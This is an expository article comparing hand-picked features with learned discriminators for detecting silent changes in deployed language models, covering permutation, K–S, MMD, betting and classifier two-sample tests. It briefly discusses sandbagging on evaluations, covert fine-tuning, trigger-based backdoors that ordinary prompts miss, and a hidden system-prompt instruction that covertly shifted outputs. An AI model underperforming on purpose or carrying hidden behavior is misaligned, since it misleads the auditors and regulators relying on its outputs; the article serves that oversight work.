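# Hand-picked features versus learned discriminators for detecting changes in model behavior

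## The detection problem and the statistics it needs

Detecting a change in a language model means deciding from its outputs whether it still behaves as it did before. Most companies and researchers reach language models through an API, and the operator can retrain or replace the model behind it at any time. Earlier studies listed in *Silent Updates* (2026) document that operators often do this without telling anyone. An auditor can track a few quantities chosen in advance, such as how often the model refuses a request, or compare whole bodies of output, sometimes with a second model trained to tell the old answers from the new ones.

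Suppose the auditor sends the same 25 prompts to a service in March and again in June, and collects ten answers to each prompt both times. The 250 answers from March, when the model was in a known state, are the reference sample, and the 250 from June are the test sample. The auditor must use these samples to decide whether the model changed.

A language model usually picks each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random, so an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt. Reading answers side by side is therefore not enough to detect a real change, which has to be distinguished from this random variation. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also measured how often a single version's answers differed when a prompt was repeated, and got 2.8% and 7.0%. *A Calibrated Instrument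 for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes those two figures as the closest published counterpart to its own test of what happens when nothing has changed.

Write $P(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the March model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ for the June model. The null hypothesis, the claim that the auditor tries to refute, is

$$H_0: \; P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \quad \text{for every answer } y \text{ and each of the 25 prompts } x.$$

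The condition "given the prompt" matters because the same model would give different answers if the questions in June were harder. The full input has to match, including any text the template adds. Gao, Liang and Guestrin noticed while preparing *Model Equality Testing* (2024) that the default template for Meta's Llama-3.1 models inserts the current date, so a prompt that looks identical in March and June may differ. The hypothesis also covers only the prompts on the list. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) states its null hypothesis for every possible prompt, which is closer to what a customer cares about, but no finite set of questions can confirm it.

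### A test on eight answers

A two-sample test is a procedure for deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes it in four steps. The statistician chooses a significance level, commonly 5%, and then summarizes the difference between the samples as a single number, the test statistic. The statistician next computes the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below the significance level, the statistician rejects the null and reports a change. This keeps the false positive rate, which is how often the test reports a change when there is none, at or below the significance level.

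A permutation test computes a p-value by shuffling the group labels. Suppose a model answers one prompt four times in March and four times in June, and the statistic is the gap in average length. The March answers are 41, 44, 47 and 52 words long, and the June answers are 50, 58, 61 and 66. The averages are 46 and 58.75, a gap of 12.75 words. If nothing changed, the month labels are arbitrary, so all 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four are equally likely. Four of these splits give a gap of at least 12.75 words in either direction, so the p-value is 4/70, or about 0.057, which is too high to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

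The example shows how little the test can detect with a very small sample. With four answers a month, the most extreme split of the answers and its mirror image give a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, so the alarm sounds only if every answer from one month is longer than every answer from the other. With three answers a month, the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1, so the alarm cannot sound however far apart the lengths are.

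With 25 prompts and ten answers to each per month, the auditor shuffles the month labels within each prompt. One prompt allows 184,756 arrangements, and all 25 together allow more than $10^{131}$, so the computer tries a random sample of them. If 11 of 999 random shuffles match or beat the observed statistic, the p-value is (11 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.012. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves when this formula is exact. The added one counts the observed arrangement, which is also one of the possible arrangements. Much software leaves it out and can report a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) identifies this as an error because no number of random shuffles can justify a p-value of zero, and leaving out the one raises the false positive rate.

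Power is how often a test reports a change when there is one of a given kind and size. People tend to leave out the kind and size. For example, a test on the refusal rate might use 250 answers a month and a 5% significance level. Under a standard approximation that treats the answers as independent, the test reports a change about three times in four if refusals rise from 4% to 10%, but only a little more than one time in six if they rise from 4% to 6%. If the model changes without affecting refusals, the test reports a change about as often as it would if the model had not changed.

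Measured power is just as uneven, so a claim that a test has high power means little unless it names the kind of change being detected. Gao and colleagues used one general-purpose test to compare Llama-3.1 8B with altered copies of itself, with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each model, much like the March and June case. The test detected a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers every time, a copy with a hidden statistical watermark in its text 62% of the time, and a copy compressed to 8-bit numbers 8% of the time. It raised a false alarm on the unaltered model 5% of the time.

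### Four choices

Anyone who builds a monitor makes four decisions, whether the result is a spreadsheet of refusal counts or a neural network.

An auditor first chooses the prompts, which can be benchmark questions, samples of ordinary use, or probe prompts, which are fixed inputs sent repeatedly to compare responses over time. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the model to pick from a short menu of letters, numbers or colors, because models pick some options more often than others and these preferences differ between models. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for inputs on which two next tokens are almost equally likely, so that a slight change in the model changes which one ranks first. If the auditor distrusts the provider, a prompt that looks like a test is a risk, because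 the provider could send just that request to the genuine model.

The tester must also choose what to record. Text is always available. Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens, and these carry far more information per request. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) needs them only for the first token of each response and compares them using a permutation test. But Chauvin and colleagues point out that only a fraction of public services provide log probabilities. Someone who has the model itself can record its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token.

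The third decision is how to turn an output into numbers, and on this the rival approaches part ways.

The last problem is deciding when the numbers justify an alarm. A permutation test does this for one comparison, but monitoring requires repeated comparisons, and a weekly test at the 5% level produces two or three false alarms a year on a model that never changes. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by treating evidence as a gambler's winnings. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each new batch of outputs, at odds that keep the stake from growing on average if the null hypothesis is true. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often the auditor checks.

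### From one chosen number to a trained discriminator

A single hand-picked feature is at one end of the third choice. A person chooses this quantity in advance and computes it from each output. *RADE* (2026) proposes a very simple one for systems that handle requests. It sorts each outcome into a type, such as answer, abstain, escalate to a human or authorize an action, and takes the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different types. If the new version gives wrong answers where the old one gave right answers, the share is zero because both answered, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness as well. For models that sample at random, the share is above zero even when nothing has changed, because two runs of the same version sometimes disagree.

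The next step is for the auditor to record several features together, here length, sentiment, correctness and refusal. The auditor then has to decide how to combine them.

Instead of listing features, the auditor can choose a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outputs are. Gao and colleagues use one that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The test then compares similarity within each sample to similarity between the two samples, which gives a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This kernel, however general, is fixed and is not learned from the answers being compared.

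A learned discriminator is a model trained on part of the data to tell the two samples apart, then tested on the rest. If it classifies the held-out answers better than chance, the auditor reports a change. This method is called the classifier two-sample test (C2ST).

These look like four separate instruments, but a little algebra shows that they are close relatives. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer is a refusal and 0 if it is not, and define a kernel $k(y, y') = f(y)f(y')$, so that two answers count as similar only when both are refusals. Call the refusal rates $a$ in March and $b$ in June. Two random March answers are then similar with probability $a^2$, two June answers with probability $b^2$, and one of each with probability $ab$. The squared MMD is the average similarity within March plus that within June, minus twice the average between them:

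$$a^2 + b^2 - 2ab = (a - b)^2.$$

Its square root, the MMD, is the difference in refusal rates. With rates of 4% and 10%, the MMD is 0.06, which is the number a refusal monitor tracks. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, prove the same for the average of any feature $f$. So a test on one feature is an MMD test with an extremely coarse kernel. The refusal kernel, for example, does not distinguish among answers that are not refusals, so the MMD would be zero if a model switched from English to French but refused equally often.

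The fixed kernel is also a list of features, but a very long one. Counting matching positions is equivalent to recording, for every token in the vocabulary and every position in the answer, whether that token appears there. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so an answer of 50 tokens has about 6.4 million yes-or-no features. Even this list misses some differences between models. Gao and colleagues show that two models can have a distance of zero when each token occurs equally often at each position, even if the models combine the tokens differently.

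Liu and colleagues show that a test on a discriminator's accuracy is also an MMD test. Its kernel is built from a single yes-or-no feature, which records which sample the discriminator assigns an answer to, and the MMD equals the distance between the accuracy and one half. However complex the training, the auditor ends up testing one bit per answer, as coarse as "refused or did not refuse". A person picks refusal as a feature before seeing any June answers, but the discriminator's feature is learned from some of those answers, so the auditor can't also use them as evidence.

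*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses a construction to show that no kernel or classifier, however rich, makes the choice unnecessary. Suppose 62,500 answers are drawn from the March model, and the "June model" only replays answers from that pile at random. The two distributions can be very different, because the March model can produce far more than 62,500 answers. But someone who draws 250 answers from the pile will, more often than not, never get the same item twice, and in that case the sample is distributed exactly like fresh answers from the March model, so no test can tell them apart. Without some assumption about the kind of change, no method guarantees power at a fixed sample size, so every monitor relies on a guess about what the change will look like.

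### Any change, or one named change

Whether a model has changed at all and whether it has become more toxic are different hypotheses, and a good test for one can be a poor test for the other. Gao and colleagues test for any change, while Richter and colleagues test for a change in a named behavior, such as toxicity or translation quality. Richter and colleagues score each answer between 0 and 1 for that behavior and test whether the distribution of scores has moved by more than a tolerance that the auditor sets. Their method is partly learned, because it uses a small neural network that learns from earlier batches how the scores differ. The network can detect a change in the spread of toxicity scores even if the average stays the same, but it receives only the scores, so it can't detect changes in the text that don't affect them.

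A test that detects any change reveals little about the cause. Chauvin and colleagues list graphics-processor models, software versions and misrouted requests among the things that can alter outputs without changing the model's weights. Miao and colleagues found that, for some models, changing only settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a user's message) triggered their test. They add that an auditor who sees only text cannot tell whether the provider substituted the model or gave it an undisclosed search tool. A regulator who certified one particular model may still want such a test, but a product team that retrains every week already knows that something changed and needs to find out whether a specific thing broke.

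The same statistics serve three rather different worries, and the reference sample comes from a different place in each.

Behavioral drift is an unannounced or unintended change in a deployed model's outputs over time. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gives lower accuracy, new refusals and broken output formats as examples. The reference sample for detecting drift is either stored earlier answers from the same service or, for a model with published weights, fresh answers from a trusted copy.

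Covert fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's behavior while the training data or the model's ordinary outputs look harmless. The reference sample comes from the model as it was before that training, which the developer should still have but an outsider may be unable to obtain.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that it could lead regulators who rely on test scores to underestimate what a model can do. The right reference sample would be the same model's answers when it is trying, but *Propensities Please* (2026) observes that the model's true capability may be unknown. The auditor may therefore have no such sample and need a substitute.

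## The case for hand-picked features

The argument for hand-picked features starts with what the people who must act on an alarm need to know. If a company's software reads a model's answers as JSON, a strict data format, its engineers need to know whether the answers are still valid JSON. *Test Before You Deploy* acknowledges that commercial tools can already detect drift in a model's output, but argues that "detection alone is not governance" because the company must still decide which changes matter to its application and how much of each it can tolerate.

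The proposed remedy is a written contract for each application. A coding assistant might have to pass more than 95% of the tests on its database code, produce valid JSON every time and commit no security violations. Each requirement describes something the company wants, so a breach is a reason to hold back an update whatever else has changed. The company can also check a contract without a reference sample, which every two-sample test needs. Checking still takes many outputs, because 50 valid JSON outputs in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%.

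In a small trial of this idea with 25 coding prompts and several Claude models, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. An engineer who sees that result knows to check the encoding. The failure is weaker evidence that the model itself had changed, because the trial ran each prompt only three to five times and some responses passed in one run and failed in another.

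The second argument is that tracking more quantities raises the chance of a false alarm. Eleven independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 43% of the time. A monitor that tracks one well-chosen quantity avoids this increase and can work with a few hundred answers, as in the earlier example of refusals rising from 4% to 10%. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) accordingly recommends a short list of indicators for silent model changes, including the distribution of output lengths and a task-specific measure of quality.

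### Testing one feature at a time

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of simple text features. They had each of five OpenAI completion models write 22,000 fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. The models ranged from text-ada-001, the least capable, to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which replaced the other four when OpenAI retired them in January 2024.

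They then computed a dozen features for each text. The simplest were the word count and the use of long words (more than six letters) and common verbs. There were also the Flesch score for reading ease, two measures of vocabulary diversity called MTLD and Maas, and a sentiment score from VADER, a program that combines a dictionary of rated words with a few rules. Four more features, called Analytic, Clout, Authentic and Tone, came from LIWC, which scores text by counting words in psychological categories. The last was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the older language model GPT-2.

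For each feature, they compared two sets of texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K–S) test. Let $F(x)$ be the share of texts in one sample whose feature value is at most $x$, and $G(x)$ the same share in the other sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

$$D = \max_x |F(x) - G(x)|.$$

In the earlier example, the March answers were 41, 44, 47 and 52 words long, and the June answers were 50, 58, 61 and 66. At 47 words, $F$ is 3/4 because three of the four March answers are at most 47 words long, and $G$ is zero because none of the June answers are. No other length gives a larger gap, so $D$ is 0.75. Of the 70 ways to split the eight answers into two groups of four, 16 give a gap at least that large, so the p-value is 0.23. The difference in averages gave a p-value of 0.057 on the same data.

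The K–S test is less sensitive here because it tests for every kind of difference, including differences in spread and shape that don't change the average. Richter and colleagues give an example of why this breadth can be worth the lower sensitivity. Two sets of behavior scores can have the same average and standard deviation while 16% of the scores in one set, and none in the other, fall below the threshold for unsafe behavior. A monitor that tracks only the average would miss this difference.

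With two large samples of $n$ texts each, the K–S test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when $D$ exceeds about $1.358\sqrt{2/n}$. This threshold is 0.12 for 250 texts per sample and 0.013 for 22,000.

Telling whole models apart was easy. When Dima and colleagues compared each model's perplexities with those of the next model in the series, $D$ ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, far above the threshold of 0.013. By the same formula, the threshold would have equaled the smallest of these gaps with only about 110 texts from each model. Comparisons of a model with itself produced no false alarms.

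Word count, long words, Analytic, Tone, vocabulary diversity, sentiment and perplexity all separated the models well with 8,800 texts per sample. At that size, Authentic, Clout, verb count and the Flesch score each missed some pairs of different models. Clout and Flesch became usable with larger samples, but verb count did not, even with 22,000 texts. Dima and colleagues conclude that complex features are unnecessary, since word count and long words did as well as any other feature.

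These were mostly large differences between models of different sizes or generations. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) groups the study with methods for telling models apart, and treats that as a separate task from detecting drift in a service whose label stays the same.

### How small a change the features detected

A provider might switch models while the auditor is still collecting answers, leaving text from both in the test sample. To see how much of the new model's text a test needs to detect the switch, Dima and colleagues started with texts from text-davinci-003 and replaced a fixed percentage at a time with texts from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, until they had replaced them all. They tested each resulting collection against the next. The table gives the percentage of these pairs that the K–S test distinguished, for collections of 22,000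 texts.

| What the test compared | 10% replaced | 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84 |
| Sentiment (VADER) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 0 |
| Vocabulary diversity (MTLD) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Verb count | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All features, Bonferroni | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Three features, Fisher | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
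| Features reduced to one number | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence embedding reduced to one number | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Word count did best, and nothing detected a 1% difference. With 11,000 texts, word count detected 97% of the 3% differences but none of the 2% ones. Sentiment detected all the 5% differences and some of the 4% ones (64% according to the paper's table, 84% according to its text).

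Word count detected the switch easily because the new model's texts were much longer, averaging 284 tokens compared with the old model's 107. If the new model had written texts of the same length, word count would have been useless. The ranking of the other features also depends on which models are compared. Long words separated whole models well across the series but failed completely here. Verb count, the least reliable feature in the earlier comparison, detected every 10% difference.

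The drops from 100 to 0 are oddly abrupt for a statistical test. If the new model's share of the texts rises by $\delta$, the gap between the two collections is $\delta$ times the gap between the two models. The models' perplexity gap was 0.365, so a 4% replacement should give a gap of about 0.015 and a 1% replacement about 0.004. The reported gaps were 0.015 for both 4% replacements and 0.003 and 0.004 for the 1% replacements. Chance alone would typically make two independent samples of 22,000 texts differ by about 0.008, so neighboring collections must have shared most of their texts. This removed nearly all the random variation and made the drops abrupt. A real monitor compares fresh answers with old ones, so near the threshold it would catch some changes and miss others.

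By the same algebra, no feature could reliably detect a 1% replacement. Even a feature that separated the two models perfectly would produce a gap of only 0.01, below the threshold of 0.013.

### Combining several features

An auditor who doesn't know which feature will change can test them all and correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number. With eleven features and an overall level of 5%, the auditor raises an alarm if any single p-value is below 0.0045. This keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5% even when the features are correlated, and the auditor can still tell which feature changed.

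Fisher's method adds up the evidence. It takes the p-values $p_1, \ldots, p_k$ from $k$ tests and computes

$$\Psi = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i,$$

which follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. Three p-values of 0.08 combine to 0.019, enough for an alarm, although none of them would raise one alone and Bonferroni would require one of them to be below 0.017. But the alarm then belongs to the three features jointly.

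Fisher's method relies heavily on the p-values being independent. If all three features were the same measurement, the method would count one p-value of 0.08 three times and report 0.019. Dima and colleagues combined word count, sentiment and MTLD, which they call "arguably independent", but they warn that measures of vocabulary diversity are sensitive to text length. A permutation test that shuffles whole texts, keeping each text's features together, would account for such correlations.

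In the mixture experiment, the two methods performed identically. Both detected every 3% difference with 22,000 texts and every 4% difference with 11,000. Word count alone did slightly better, but this is still a good result for the combined tests because an auditor can't know in advance that word count will be the best feature.

### The sentence-embedding comparison

The last two rows of the table do not show that hand-picked features beat a trained discriminator. Dima and colleagues ran each text through all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then reduced each embedding to a single number with the UMAP algorithm and applied the K–S test to the results. This method detected differences of 10% but nothing smaller, while word count detected differences as small as 3%.

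But nothing in that procedure was trained to tell the two models apart. The embedding network was trained beforehand on other text. UMAP is designed to keep similar texts close together, and it was not given labels showing which model wrote each text. The reviews, news stories and tweets probably differ mainly in format and topic, and a single number that captures those differences may carry little information about which model wrote a text. Dima and colleagues did not train a discriminator, which would use the labels to search all the numbers in the embedding for whatever separates the models.

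The row above it suggests that the compression is the problem. After reduction with UMAP, the hand-picked features did even worse than the embedding reduced the same way. They detected 90% of the 10% differences with 22,000 texts and only 10% with 11,000, compared with 100% and 50% for the embedding. Word count was among those features, so UMAP discarded most of a signal that was clearly in its input.

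### When the name of the feature misleads

Dima and colleagues also used a newer chat model, Llama 3 70B, to test whether a feature could reveal a hidden instruction. The model wrote 3,000 book reviews under each of three system prompts: an ordinary one, the same prompt with an added line describing the model as the "darkest and saddest LLM ever", and a version with "brightest and happiest" instead. Both added lines began with an instruction to ignore what followed. The reviews looked normal to a reader, but K–S tests on sentiment separated both altered sets from the original, with p-values around $10^{-25}$.

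A named feature describes how the output changed, but the cause can be quite different from what the change suggests. Average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 with the sad instruction and, surprisingly, also fell to 0.48 with the happy one. An engineer who learned that the reviews had become gloomier would probably not suspect that someone had told the model to be cheerful.

Some feature names may also misdescribe the symptom. LIWC's Authentic score comes from studies of how people write when they lie, including one about a mock crime. A drop in that score shows that a model's word choice has changed, but it is poor evidence that the model has become deceptive.

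### Auditing one behavior, with a tolerance

Richter and colleagues use the term behavioral shift auditing for their betting test, which ignores changes in a behavior smaller than a set tolerance. The auditor sends each prompt to both the reference model and the current model and scores both answers, for example for toxicity. The small neural network $\phi$ then bets on how the two scores will differ. If $b$ is the reference model's score and $b'$ the current model's, each prompt multiplies the gambler's stake by

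$$\frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance.

Suppose the tolerance is zero and the network has learned to give 0.2 to low toxicity scores and −0.2 to high ones. A prompt multiplies the stake by 1.4 if the reference model's answer is polite and the current model's is toxic, and by 0.6 if the reverse is true. If nothing has changed, these two outcomes are equally likely and the stake does not grow on average. Nine prompts in a row of the first kind would raise the stake from 1 to above the alarm level of 20.

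With a positive tolerance $\epsilon$, the gambler pays a fee on every prompt. The null hypothesis becomes that the distance between the two score distributions is at most $\epsilon$, where the distance is the largest average difference $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any permitted network can achieve. Under this hypothesis, the average multiplier is at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which never exceeds 1, so the 5% limit on false alarms still holds. If the distance is greater than $\epsilon$, the test eventually detects it, provided the network learns well enough.

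The toxicity study used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on unsafe answers removed their safety training, and ten versions of each model were saved along the way. With a tolerance of zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts to detect more heavily altered versions.

In a second experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and turning data into text, and average toxicity rose. They set a strict tolerance of 0.0038, the distance produced by a change in sampling settings alone, and the test flagged all five versions. As they raised the tolerance towards a version's actual distance from the original, the test detected the change less often, as intended. The most toxic version, trained on describing code,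 detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less. Monitoring a named property can therefore be useful even when nobody expects the training to affect it.

The translation study used BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a reference translation. Richter and colleagues set the test to tolerate as much change as adding worked examples to the prompt could produce. For Llama 3 8B this gave a tolerance of 0.0072, and the test distinguished the model from Aya-23-8B, a better translator, in nearly all runs after only 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, the same rule gave a tolerance of 0.0604. The test then reported no change between that model and Aya-23-35B in ten runs of up to 600 prompts, although the average BLEU score was 0.079 for one and 0.123 for the other. This is what the auditor asked for, but the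 same rule can give a tolerance eight times larger for one model than for another.

Setting the number is also harder than the guarantee makes it look. The 5% limit holds for the true distance, but the auditor can only estimate that distance by training a network. In the toxicity data, the estimates for altered models were still rising when Richter and colleagues ran out of prompts.

### A named property with a learned scorer

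A hand-picked feature can still be measured with a learned model. Richter and colleagues, for example, measured toxicity with Perspective API, a machine-learning model whose score estimates the share of readers who would find a text toxic. For a property like toxicity, there may be no good alternative to a learned measure.

Scoring answers with a classifier such as Perspective API makes the monitor depend on a second model. Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for how researchers evaluate language models. If a classifier closes between a March sample and a June one, an auditor can still compare them by scoring both with a new tool, but only if they kept the March answers and not just the scores.

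Mixing scorers would be a serious mistake, because a monitor that switched judges between measurements could report a large change in a model that had not changed. *RAudit* (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judge the same set of responses that several models gave to criticism. Under GPT-5.2, the stronger judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's net score fell from +30 to −11, and its classification changed from discerning to sycophantic.

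A scorer's flaws matter less when the same scorer is used on both samples. Richter and colleagues point out that a consistent distortion, such as scoring everything too low, affects both samples and need not hide a difference. When they added random noise to the toxicity scores, the test needed more prompts but eventually reached the same detection rates.

### What a longer list costs

The main objection to hand-picked features is that they omit whatever nobody thought of. *Test Before You Deploy* concedes that its hand-written prompts lack "principled coverage guarantees" and that its thresholds are based on intuition.

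Defenders reply that the auditor can lengthen the list and correct the threshold for the extra tests. Dima and colleagues recommend a Bonferroni correction because the auditor then doesn't have to pick the best feature in advance. Richter and colleagues propose giving the betting network several behavior scores at once. But their test has only one tolerance for the whole set, so an auditor who wants to allow some drift in style and none in toxicity has to run separate tests with a Bonferroni correction. The prompts must also give every behavior on the list some chance to appear.

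Testing more features makes each test moderately less sensitive. With samples of 22,000 texts, correcting for eleven features raises the K–S gap that triggers an alarm from 0.013 to 0.017, and the auditor needs about 65% more texts to detect the same change in any one feature. This is why testing word count alone detected most of the 2% replacements and the corrected eleven-feature test detected none. The required sample grows slowly as more features are added, reaching about 2.2 times the single-feature size for 100 features.

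The practical burden may be greater. Someone has to build and maintain a scorer for each behavior, and Richter and colleagues consider designing good scorers for deception, sandbagging and hallucination an open problem. Each added feature can also raise statistically correct alarms about changes nobody cares about, which reduces the advantage of watching only what matters.

Correcting the threshold also doesn't help detect changes that the listed features miss. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test would not catch a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts never set it off. Hand-picked features can also miss changes that appear in responses to ordinary prompts. If a model began recommending one company's products in reviews that kept their usual length, tone and vocabulary, every feature on Dima and colleagues'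 list could stay the same.

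## The case for learned discriminators

A classifier trained on the March and June reviews could catch the product recommendations that a fixed list of features misses, because the company's name appears more often in June. Advocates of learned discriminators use cases like this to argue that nobody can list in advance every way a model may change, so the feature should be learned from the data. Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, compare the method to how a person would study complicated data, by looking at some of it, forming a hypothesis and checking it on the rest.

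### The test step by step

Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe the classifier two-sample test in five steps. The auditor labels every March answer 0 and every June answer 1, then shuffles the answers and splits them into a training set and a held-out set. The auditor trains a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that an answer comes from June. The classifier then assigns each held-out answer to a month, and the auditor records the share it gets right. Finally, the auditor compares that share with chance.

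With 250 answers from each of two months and half of the total held out, the classifier is tested on 250 answers. If the model has not changed, the classifier can only guess which month each answer came from, and it gets about 125 right. The auditor reports a change at 139 or more correct, which guessing would reach a little over 4% of the time. The test must use held-out answers because a flexible classifier can memorize its training answers and score 100% on them even when nothing has changed.

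In an early experiment on text, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine-learning conference papers from different subject categories. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of categories, while a standard kernel test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair. Subject categories differ far more than two versions of a language model usually do, so the experiment provides little evidence about detecting subtle changes.

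### What the accuracy measures

Write $P$ and $Q$ for the distributions of March and June answers over the whole list of prompts, and let $A$ be the set of answers that a classifier assigns to June. The classifier is right about June answers inside $A$ and March answers outside it. With equal numbers from each month, its expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}Q(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - P(A)\bigr) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(Q(A) - P(A)\bigr).$$

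The best choice of $A$ contains every answer that is more probable in June than in March. For that set, $Q(A) - P(A)$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. So

$$\text{best possible accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

An accuracy of 60% therefore means that the total variation distance is at least 0.2, apart from sampling error. The formula also limits the expected accuracy of any classifier. If refusals rise from 4% to 10% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.06 and the maximum expected accuracy is 53%. If a change affects only 1% of answers, the maximum is 50.5%.

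Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$, the held-out set has $n$ answers and the significance level is $\alpha$, then

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With 250 held-out answers and a 5% level, the test detects a change 94% of the time if the classifier is right 60% of the time, but only 47% of the time if it is right 55% of the time. Raising the second figure to 80% would take about 620 held-out answers.

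The formula covers only held-out answers, and the auditor needs other answers to train the classifier. A flexible classifier can find subtler patterns and so raise $\epsilon$, but it needs more training answers, which leaves fewer for the test.

### Getting more out of the same answers

Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the classifier was. *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks* (Cheng and Cloninger, 2019) instead uses the logit, which is the logarithm of the classifier's odds that a data point came from one sample rather than the other. The test statistic is the difference between the average logits of the two held-out samples.

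Suppose the auditor holds out 500 reviews from each month, and 20 of the June reviews recommend the company. The classifier recognizes those 20 with near certainty. It can't tell which month the other 980 came from and gets about half of them right, so its accuracy is about 51%, below the 52.6% needed for an alarm. But the 20 large logits all fall in June, which a random shuffle of the months would produce less than once in a million tries. This difference shows up in the average logits as long as the other logits stay close to zero.

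Shuffling the month labels takes little compute because the classifier scores each held-out answer only once. After each shuffle, the computer only has to recompute the averages, without retraining the classifier.

Kübler and colleagues explain why ordinary machine-learning software is good at finding such scores. They call any function $h$ that gives each output a number a witness function, and test the gap between its averages in the two samples. In large samples, power depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, $\mathrm{SNR}(h)$, which is the gap divided by a measure of how much $h$ varies within the samples. They prove that if the samples are equal in size and $h$ is rescaled to predict the labels as well as it can, its average squared error is

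$$\frac{1/4}{1 + \mathrm{SNR}(h)^2}.$$

The function with the smallest error therefore has the highest signal-to-noise ratio. An auditor who uses a standard program to predict the labels 0 and 1 as accurately as possible is in effect searching for the most powerful test.

Kübler and colleagues trained their classifiers with AutoGluon, which tries many kinds of model within a time limit, here five minutes. They tested them on a benchmark that applies 33 alterations, such as added noise, rotations or a missing category, to each of two image collections. With 500 images per sample, tests that used the classifiers' probabilities detected 61% of the alterations on average, and tests that used only their yes-or-no decisions detected 51%. An earlier classifier test with one fixed design had detected 42%.

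Liu and colleagues go further and learn a kernel. A neural network turns each output into a list of features, and a simple kernel compares those features. The auditor trains the network on half the data to maximize the estimated squared MMD divided by its standard deviation, which approximately maximizes power, and then runs a permutation test on the other half. The deep kernel learns only which features matter in training, and the held-out outputs are then compared with each other, whereas a classifier test can only apply a complete scoring rule learned in training to the held-out data.

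The table gives the percentage of real differences that each method detected at the 5% level. The Higgs data are measurements of particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons. The MNIST comparison is between real handwritten digits and computer-generated ones, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs collected to match an older one. The Gaussian kernel has a fixed shape, and only its width is learned.

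| Benchmark and outputs per sample | Classifier accuracy | Classifier logit | Gaussian kernel | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs, 3,000 | 25.7 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 40.3 |
| Higgs, 5,000 | 59.2 | 44.7 | 65.9 | 69.9 |
| MNIST, 200 | 19.3 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 55.5 |
| MNIST, 400 | 64.6 | 70.6 | 36.3 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10.1, about 1,000 | 45.2 | 52.9 | 31.6 | 74.4 |

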